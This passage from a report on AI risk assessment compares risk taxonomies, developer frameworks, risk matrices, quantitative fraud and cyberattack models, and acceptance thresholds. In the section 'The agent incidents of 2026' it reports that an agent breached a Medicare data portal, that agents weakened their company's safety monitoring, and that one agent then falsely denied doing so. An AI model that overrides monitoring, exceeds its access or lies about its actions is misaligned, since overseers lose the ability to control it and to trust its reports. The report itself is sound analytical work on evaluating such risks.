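Developers' own safety frameworks are similarly short. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI put five more areas under research, including nuclear and radiological weapons. The table compares its choices with the two official lists.

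| Harm | NIST profile | EU Code's named risks | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Under research |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, in information security | Yes | Tracked |
| Loss of human control | No heading of its own | Yes | Self-improvement tracked; other forms under research |
| Manipulation of opinion | Partly, in information integrity | Yes | Removed in April 2025 |
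| Discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Leaks of personal data | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No | No |

Other developers chose different risk categories. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons and AI research, but only monitored cyberattacks without setting a threshold. A company that copied its categories from a single rival would miss any risks that rival had left out.

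### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk passes all five of these tests:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
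- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

The severity test alone excludes most of what goes wrong with chatbots. The chatbot-assisted bank fraud and the WannaCry attack on the NHS both fall far below its threshold. Discrimination against job applicants would too, unless someone could show enormous economic damage.

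The last test excludes harms that could be very large but arrive slowly. Gradual over-reliance on machines, for example, does its damage at no particular moment, and people could in principle change course at any time, though they might not. The measurability test can exclude a serious danger because nobody can test for it. OpenAI thought nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones, but moved them to its research list partly because it cannot study them fully without classified information.

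OpenAI argues that a high bar keeps attention on the worst outcomes and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. It said it removed persuasion because the problem needs solutions across society, and that it would continue to prohibit political manipulation and investigate misuse. This division of work is reasonable, but readers cannot treat the three tracked categories as OpenAI's full account of what its models might do. A company that filled in a register using only those categories would leave most of it blank.

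### What government documents cover

Researchers have also used the MIT taxonomy to see which risks lawmakers write about. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced a classification of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

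A language model scored each document's coverage of each subdomain as 1 (no mention), 2 (a brief mention without specific measures) or 3 (a clear account of measures, usually a paragraph or more). CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the project's comparison and classified the full set. Six documents is a small trial for an archive of a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes the patterns as indicative while systematic validation continues.

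*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores to examine 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Some of its counts show how uneven the coverage is.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that set out measures in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Unreliable performance | 261 (38%) | 71 |
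| Races between developers or states | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud and scams | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| AI systems that pursue their own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

The most and least covered risks are much the same in the wider archive, which is also mostly American. The table omits "governance failure", which 267 federal documents appear to mention, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model did not understand that category well enough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to mark risks as covered in documents that don't cover them, so the true figures may be lower.

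A low count doesn't prove that a risk lacks regulation. Only 20% of the federal documents on fraud also mention finance, although the experts Hung and colleagues cite rate that sector extremely vulnerable to fraud. But American banks operate under many general laws, which AGORA usually leaves out because they were not written with AI in mind. AGORA also includes bills that never passed. The counts measure what officials chose to write about. They are useful to a developer mainly as a warning that it can comply with AI rules and still overlook some risks.

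*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical. It scores 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement, and the average score is 0.64. Companies' voluntary policies covered risks from frontier models best. One person assigned these scores, but the lack of detail they indicate matches what Hung and colleagues found.

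### Records of actual incidents

Most catalogues contain predictions, which incident databases can help to check. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, usually with links to news stories, and the OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that sorts reported incidents by cause, domain, severity and the people affected, so readers can compare them with the predictions in its repository.

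A single well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible, and it often shows how the harm came about, which is hard to learn from a list of headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) includes a framework that researchers built from 499 incidents with generative AI. It also includes one from the research organisation MITRE that draws on 135 incidents with chatbots and links the risks to safeguards. A team drawing a fishbone diagram could start from one of these cases instead of an imagined one.

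The databases are much worse at showing how common a harm is, because they favour cases that attract attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use chatbots in 50,000 frauds in a year and one in 10,000 is reported in the news, while chatbots give 20 bizarre answers in public and half are reported. A database would gain five frauds and ten bizarre answers. Counting entries would make bizarre answers look twice as common as fraud, although fraud is 2,500 times as common.

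Some harms hardly appear in these catalogues. Over-reliance builds up without a dated event to report, and outsiders seldom hear of failures inside a company unless the company discloses them. Openness can therefore make a developer look worse than its rivals. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company with as many cases but no policy of disclosing them would have a clean record. A rising count is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect more accidents, more users or more interest from reporters.

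### How much a long list helps

Peter Slattery, who leads the MIT project, worries that decision-makers will consult overviews without realising they are incomplete and develop "collective blind spots". By his figures, the average framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, so a company that chose one framework at random would probably miss most of them.

A common vocabulary also helps. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean keeping a model from leaking its training data or keeping citizens free from government surveillance. Two companies could both report that they had dealt with privacy risks after doing entirely different work, and an auditor comparing them would need to know which subdomain each meant.

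The most serious objection is that a list of 1,725 entries looks complete. Between August 2024 and December 2025, the repository grew from about 770 entries to more than 1,700, but the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24, with the addition of multi-agent risks. This could be because the categories already cover nearly everything, because new frameworks mostly repeat older ones, or because headings such as "lack of capability or robustness" are broad enough to include almost any new entry. The growth figures can't show which explanation is right.

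The repository seems to have gaps at a finer level. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that it has no main category for identity governance, meaning control over the accounts, keys and permissions that people and programs hold. The paper offers its own taxonomy to fill the gap, so its authors have some interest in finding one. A security engineer could also file the problem under "AI system security vulnerabilities", but that heading would not prompt her to check whether an agent still has a password it no longer needs. The repository's maintainers review suggestions twice a year, which lets them fix a gap after somebody has noticed it.

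Long lists also lack a ranking. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so student plagiarism and engineered pandemics appear side by side. The MIT group has since surveyed 272 experts to set priorities, but Hung and colleagues report that the median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" in 17 of the 24 subdomains. Those ratings would give a bank little help in deciding which risks to address first. A survey of AI in general also cannot rate the risk from a particular model with particular tools.

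Overlap between entries may mislead a researcher who counts them to find neglected subjects, but a company using the list as a checklist loses only a few minutes when it meets the same risk twice. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use. A single reviewer decided where to put each such risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

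Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that naming risks is the easy part and that almost all catalogues do no more than that. They trace one risk, the leak of personal information, from seven frameworks that list it to test results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers placed an email address in the model's context and checked whether the model would reveal it. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when given no examples of such a disclosure, 51% when given one, and 84% when given three. A company that tested only without examples could have marked privacy as checked without finding the leak.

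Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for an audit company that sells this kind of testing and keeps most of its methods private. They took the figures from a published benchmark on a model that is now old. Their example is still a fair criticism of treating risk assessment as a checklist, but it is a weaker argument against catalogues themselves, since their own method begins with a taxonomy of 70 subcategories.

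### The agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

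A developer who had gone through the MIT subdomains at the start of the year would have found both kinds of event. One subdomain covers AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, including by deception, and another covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking. But cyberattacks also have their own subdomain under malicious actors, and a team that read only that one would have pictured a criminal directing the AI. The October cases fit the causal taxonomy awkwardly. The entity is an AI system, and the timing is post-deployment if internal use counts as deployment, but intent would have to be entered as "other" because OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

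The EU Code's "cyber offence" and "loss of control" headings also fit. NIST's "information security" heading would have raised the subject of hacking, but none of the twelve headings in NIST's list covers a system that disregards its operator's wishes.

Such matches are easy to find in hindsight, because broad headings fit almost any failure. OpenAI's own list is better evidence that the risk was foreseen, because it was specific and came first. In April 2025 OpenAI made "Undermining Safeguards" one of its research categories and defined it to include deception and sabotage of the measures placed on a model. Identifying the risk did not prevent the October cases, which the company reported more than a year later.

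The headings could not supply the detail a register entry needs, such as which systems an agent could reach, who would notice if it switched off a monitor, and who would warn the people affected. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, and no heading in these lists would have prompted OpenAI to plan for that delay.

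## Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is

Every entry in a risk register needs a likelihood and a severity, and many organisations estimate them with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors put each risk in a box, and the colour of the box determines how urgently the organisation deals with it. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that people used matrices for risks ranging from terrorism to highway construction, partly because national and international standards had encouraged them. Little research, he added, had checked whether they improved decisions. He also objected that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

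### How a matrix gets the order wrong

Suppose likelihood runs from 0 to 1 and severity from 0 to 100, and a company splits both scales at the midpoint. A risk in the upper half of both scales is red, a risk in the upper half of only one is amber, and the rest are green. A leak of customer records has a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 95, so it is amber. A service outage has a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 55, so it is red. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the opposite order:

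Leak: 0.45 × 95 = 42.75

Outage: 0.55 × 55 = 30.25

The company would deal with the outage first, although the leak is the larger risk by about 40%. A grid with more boxes makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them. A rarer harm has to be more severe to match a common one, so risks of equal size lie along a curve, which the straight edges of the boxes can't follow exactly.

The errors get worse when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, as they often are. For example, three risks might be 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, 0.40 × 35 = 14 and 0.10 × 65 = 6.5. The risk of 14 is more than twice either of the others, but it is green because it falls below the midpoint on both scales, while the other two are amber. Ranking these risks at random would do better on average. These examples show that the colours may not reflect an underlying numerical ranking, although Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem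 and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes a widespread belief that they do.

Some companies number the rows and columns of a risk matrix from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers. The result looks more exact than it is because the numbers only show an order, so a likelihood of 4 need not be twice a likelihood of 2. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects pitfalls of this kind and argues for using real quantities with probability distributions instead. A matrix can still be useful for going through a long list of risks quickly and starting discussions about the ratings, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

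### Building an estimate in stages

A quantitative risk model replaces the coloured box with a calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method that borrows from nuclear power, finance and other industries. In an invented example, a company about to release a chatbot worries about payment fraud, in which a criminal poses as a firm's chief executive and persuades someone in the finance department to transfer money.

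The company first chooses a scenario. Murray and colleagues define one by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Their cyberattack categories alone allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible, common in past data and likely to change with AI. The company chooses organised criminals attacking large British firms through impersonation by email.

It then splits the scenario into parts that someone can estimate: how many criminals there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much a success costs. The chance of success needs splitting further, because the criminal has to write a convincing request, the employee has to believe it, the payment has to pass the firm's checks, and the criminal has to move the money before a bank freezes it. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But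 if the stages are too narrow, each expert may imagine a different attack, and the combined figures may not describe any attack that could really happen.

The third step is a baseline without AI, which comes mostly from records of past attacks. Suppose 40 gangs make five attempts each, or 200 a year, and the chances of getting through the four stages are 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%. Each percentage applies only to attempts that got through the stage before, so the company can multiply them, and 5% of attempts succeed. At £2 million per success, the expected loss is:

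200 × 5% × £2m = £20m a year

Next, the company picks an indicator of the chatbot's ability, usually its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. It asks experts how each part of the scenario would change if criminals had a model that could do the tasks up to a given difficulty. Suppose the experts expect 50 gangs to make six attempts each, or 300 a year. They think 64% of requests would be convincing, up from 50%, and employees would believe 50% of those, up from 40%. The chatbot doesn't help with the firm's checks or the bank, so 8% of attempts succeed:

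300 × 8% × £2m = £48m a year

The difference of £28 million is the chatbot's marginal risk, the risk it adds to the baseline. The extra attempts alone would have raised the loss to £30 million, and the higher success rate alone to £32 million. Together they raise the loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases, because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

The last step deals with uncertainty. For every part, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then draws a random value for each part from these ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

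### How far the £28 million can move

The spread can be very wide. The table changes one assumption in the fraud example at a time.

| Assumption | Loss without the chatbot | Loss with the chatbot | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £20m | £48m | £28m |
| Chatbot helps little: 220 attempts, 5.5% succeed | £20m | £24.2m | £4.2m |
| Chatbot helps a lot: 400 attempts, 12% succeed | £20m | £96m | £76m |
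| Success rate without AI was really 7% | £28m | £48m | £20m |
| Average loss is £1m | £10m | £24m | £14m |
| Firms respond with better checks, so 3% succeed | £20m | £18m | –£2m |

The fraud loss is lower in the last row because of the firms' better checks, which would have reduced it even without the chatbot, so the row is not evidence that the chatbot reduces fraud.

To do a small version of the computer's simulation by hand, suppose that 220, 300 and 400 attempts are equally likely, and so are success rates of 5.5%, 8% and 12%. The nine combinations give extra losses from £4.2 million to £76 million, with an average of £32 million. The average is higher than the median of £28 million because the high losses are further from the median than the low ones.

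This assumes that the number of attempts and the success rate vary independently, but more criminals will probably try a fraud that works more often. If the two always rose and fell together, only three combinations would remain. The average would rise to £36 million, and the chance of the worst result would rise from one in nine to one in three. Murray and colleagues leave this connection out of their models to keep the calculations manageable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. Checking it is laborious, because a model with five parts has ten pairs that might be connected, and a model with ten parts has 45.

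Rare, very large losses are also hard to estimate. If one successful fraud in a hundred cost £100 million instead of £2 million, the expected loss with the chatbot would rise from £48 million to about £72 million. But nearly four years in five would have no such fraud, so a short record would probably miss the risk. Murray and colleagues ask experts about the average loss. They warn that this probably underestimates risks with extreme outcomes, which they would prefer to model separately.

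### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Their baseline data came mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, in which an AI model must find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws.

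Estimating the effect of AI took the most work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave up to 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The experts made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Because this process takes weeks or months per scenario, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

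In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025 than when they used none. It rose the most for amateur phishing. The increases came from more attackers in some scenarios and from higher success rates or larger losses in others, so a developer who looked only at whether its model made attacks more successful would miss part of the risk. These results are for models that solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra are far better at attacking networks.

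The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

(lowest possible value + 4 × best guess + highest possible value) ÷ 6

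Suppose the baseline loss has a best guess of £10 million and a range of £1 million to £100 million, which gives an expected loss of £23.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but gives a range of £5 million to £15 million, the expected loss drops to £10 million because the range changed. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so an apparent benefit of AI could be an artefact of those ranges.

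Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with people only in the ransomware scenario for small firms. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The people also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the test task was.

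Eight of the nine results therefore depend on simulated experts, whose estimates were much lower than people's in the one available comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They have some evidence that expert review catches errors in the baseline. In a small trial for the methodology paper, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and he was checking figures for a world without AI, which are easier to judge.

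### Using broad bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that exact probabilities can't be determined for harms with no precedent. They ask assessors to choose from nine bands of likelihood and six of severity. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The lowest severity band starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths.

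Assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and tools, asking what harm each could cause if it were as strong as it could plausibly be. They also consider both competence and incompetence, since a model can do harm by succeeding at a dangerous task or by failing at a useful one. They then break each scenario into steps, for example:

chance of harm = chance the ability exists × chance someone misuses it, if it exists × chance the misuse causes harm

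Suppose a team estimates these at 50%, 10% and 1% for an attack that would kill about 1,000 people. Multiplying them gives a likelihood of 1 in 2,000. Any one of the three estimates could be 1.5 times as large without moving the scenario into a higher likelihood band. A table then combines the likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, which is 4 in this case.

This table is a risk matrix, so Cox's objection still applies. Judged by deaths alone, a 1 in 50 chance of two deaths gets a level of 4, while a 9 in 100,000 chance of 30,000 deaths gets a 3, even though the expected number of deaths is nearly 70 times higher in the second case (2.7 versus 0.04). Assessors can reduce this problem by writing down the estimates behind the level. Wisakanto and colleagues also require them to record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the answer would change if those were wrong.

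If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team keeps the highest well-supported estimate. The summary also shows only the highest level for each group of abilities. Using the highest value prevents an average from hiding a serious risk, but it can also hide many moderate risks that add up. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their spreadsheet tool was only starting its first user tests when they described it, so there was little evidence on whether different teams would reach similar answers.

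### Why a test score is not a risk

Capability tests are the easiest evidence to gather for these estimates. Developers can run the same tests on every new model, which is why Murray and colleagues built their method around them. But the tests measure only what a model can do. Jackson and colleagues call a capability a source of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

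In the payment fraud example, suppose a new chatbot wrote messages so convincing that every employee believed them. The firm's checks and the bank would still stop three attempts in four, so the success rate could not exceed 25%, even if the chatbot's writing score kept improving. A chatbot that wrote no better than the criminals but got every payment past the firm's checks would double the baseline success rate to 10%. That is higher than the 8% in the main example, and a writing test would not detect the increase.

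Tests can also miss what a model can do, because a tester's failure to get it to complete a dangerous task doesn't prove that it can't. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore treat test results as a lower bound on a model's ability and expect its full ability usually to be greater. A criminal might succeed where a tester failed by rewording a request, connecting the model to better tools or trying again. If a model has a one in ten chance of completing a task on each independent try, it has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten tries.

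For the same reason, the score depends on the rules of the test. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues told experts to assume that a model can do a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Their cyber risk models instead used the hardest task a model could complete in a single attempt. A model that succeeds half the time would fail the nine-in-ten rule but could easily pass on a single attempt. Small changes to the set-up can matter even more, as in the privacy test Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite.

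Even a careful test may have little to do with the harm. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they also used hacking tests to estimate AI's effect on phishing. The largest increase in their results therefore comes from a scenario their indicators fit poorly. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted tests designed for particular scenarios and welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into.

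### Trials with people and expert forecasts

A human uplift study measures a model's effect more directly. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. For the payment fraud, they could recruit 200 volunteers to write messages to people playing finance staff. If those people believed 40% of the messages written without the chatbot and 50% of those written with it, the study would supply one of the percentages in the calculation.

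A trial with 100 volunteers in each group would give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 24 points higher. If the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the extra loss could be anywhere from about £15 million to £41 million. The volunteers may also be less skilled or less determined than real criminals.

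Uplift studies are expensive, and their results apply to a model that may soon be replaced. Some are impossible, since nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a controlled trial. Yet developers may come to need these studies more. Jackson and colleagues expect figures for attacks without AI to become harder to find as attackers use AI routinely. Companies will then have no recent baseline unless they recruit people to work without AI.

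Expert forecasts can cover what tests and trials cannot, such as attacks that nobody can stage and models that nobody has built. However, experts struggle to give useful estimates without test results or past incidents. They also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, who hardly allowed for the possibility that the other experts knew better. These correlations measure consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could have been wrong.

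Incident records can later show whether the forecasts were right, but only if the records are detailed enough. Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped, even when other sources confirm that it did. Estimates of the damage from an attack also vary a lot between sources.

### Harms that resist numbers

Some harms are easy to count but hard to compare with others. Suppose 50,000 qualified people from a minority group apply for jobs through a recruitment tool, and the tool's wrongful rejection rate is 4 percentage points higher for them than for other applicants. That is 2,000 additional wrongful rejections. A company could estimate this difference more reliably than most of the figures in the fraud example by sending the tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent background.

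Severity is the difficult part to estimate. The company could add up lost wages, but people also object to discrimination because it is unfair, regardless of how much money is lost. Wisakanto and colleagues' severity scale covers deaths, money, jobs, the environment and social disorder, but not unequal treatment. The nearest measure is the number of people out of work for a year, which puts 2,000 people in the lowest band, "marginal but non-trivial". They would be in the same band if they came from every part of society.

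Wisakanto and colleagues describe how such a harm can grow. A biased diagnostic tool makes small errors that add up, other hospitals adopt similar tools, and the same patients are at a disadvantage wherever they go. Doctors adapt their practice to the tools, which makes the bias harder to undo. An assessor can record this sequence, the size of the gap and the group affected without giving them a value in pounds. Jackson and colleagues leave algorithmic bias out of their agenda for quantitative modelling, though they think it may raise some of the same questions.

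Loss of control is hard to quantify for a different reason. Without AI, no AI system can escape human control, so there is no baseline from which to measure an increase. Murray and colleagues find the same problem with new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, so an expert cannot express a model's effect as a percentage increase. The whole estimate has to come from judgement. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

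A very wide probability range may still be useful when the harm is enormous. An event that would kill 3.5 million people, with a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in a thousand, has an expected toll of between 3.5 and 3,500 deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the size of such a harm, and whether it is reasonably plausible, should matter more to a decision than its exact probability. Their argument is weakest on what counts as plausible, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any benefit. A developer can assess plausibility better by breaking the scenario into steps and looking for evidence that the model lacks an ability the scenario requires. But that evidence usually comes from tests the model failed, and failing a test is weak proof that it lacks the ability.

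### Whether rough numbers inform or mislead

Supporters of rough numerical estimates think the numbers make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage would clearly be wrong if losses stayed the same. Publishing the figures also lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

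This works better for large effects than for small ones. In the fraud example, about ten attempts a year succeed without the chatbot, and chance alone would make the number vary between about four and 17 in nearly all years. If 24 succeeded after the release, as in the main estimate, the company would have good reason to think something had changed. If the chatbot helped only a little, about 12 would succeed, and the company couldn't distinguish that from an ordinary year.

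The main objection to numerical estimates is that they look more certain than they are. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands partly to avoid this. Different teams may also structure the same scenario differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. They also think building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence.

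The objection is strongest when a company reports a single figure. A manager who sees only "£28 million" may not know that the extra loss could be £4 million or £76 million. A manager who sees the whole range can at least tell which decisions the estimate supports. If the company had set a limit beforehand of £3 million of extra fraud a year, the chatbot would exceed it even if it helped criminals only a little. It would stay within a limit of £100 million even if it helped them a lot. A limit of £30 million falls inside the range, so the company would need better evidence to tell whether the chatbot met it.

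## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A company can only base a release decision on a risk estimate if it can compare the estimate with an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much risk is tolerable. In the payment fraud example, the choice of criterion mattered as much as the estimate. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have used numerical risk limits for decades, but AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead.

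### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the limits that several industries use. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit is this strict because airlines fly so many hours. If a country's airlines flew 20 million hours a year, a failure with exactly this probability would happen about once in 50 years. At one in a million per hour, it would happen about 20 times a year.

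Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk to a member of the public as "unacceptable" if the chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The principle comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974, and the shipping and aerospace industries have since adopted it.

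ALARP would change the result for the coding assistant in the risk register example. Its developer stopped once the residual risk, £375,000 a year, was under the limit of £500,000. If the developer also had a lower limit of £50,000, the assistant would fall between the two and the developer would have to keep looking for improvements. A new check that cost £150,000 a year and prevented £100,000 of losses would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The developer could refuse a check that cost £5 million. Critics complain that ALARP is vague about the cases in between, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

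Regulators have set their limits based on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, by copying other industries, or, less often, by weighing costs against benefits. Copying may explain why many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for the death of any one person. They agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances is at the lenient end of this range, and a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is at the strict end.

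An AI developer therefore can't look up the correct number, but these industries show that a limit must specify the period and population it covers. US nuclear regulators, for example, count people within one mile of a plant when assessing the risk to individuals and within 50 miles for the risk to society. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit AI companies' planning, but that period would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The population would probably have to be the whole world, since developers sell their services globally.

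### Capability thresholds in the 2026 frameworks

The table gives examples of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods |
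| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No separate threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

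None of these thresholds includes a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's document does quantify severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for "severe scale".

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches no threshold because such a model should lack the abilities to contribute much to severe harm. If a model reaches one, a governance body must decide whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" before external release. The most serious thresholds also require a safety case. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds in some areas for harm that would be significant but not severe.

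A developer can therefore release a model that has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two levels as High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open new ones. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching the threshold had shown that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, but OpenAI still had to decide whether the risk was acceptable with them.

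METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists eight companies, including these three, whose policies set conditions for halting development.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

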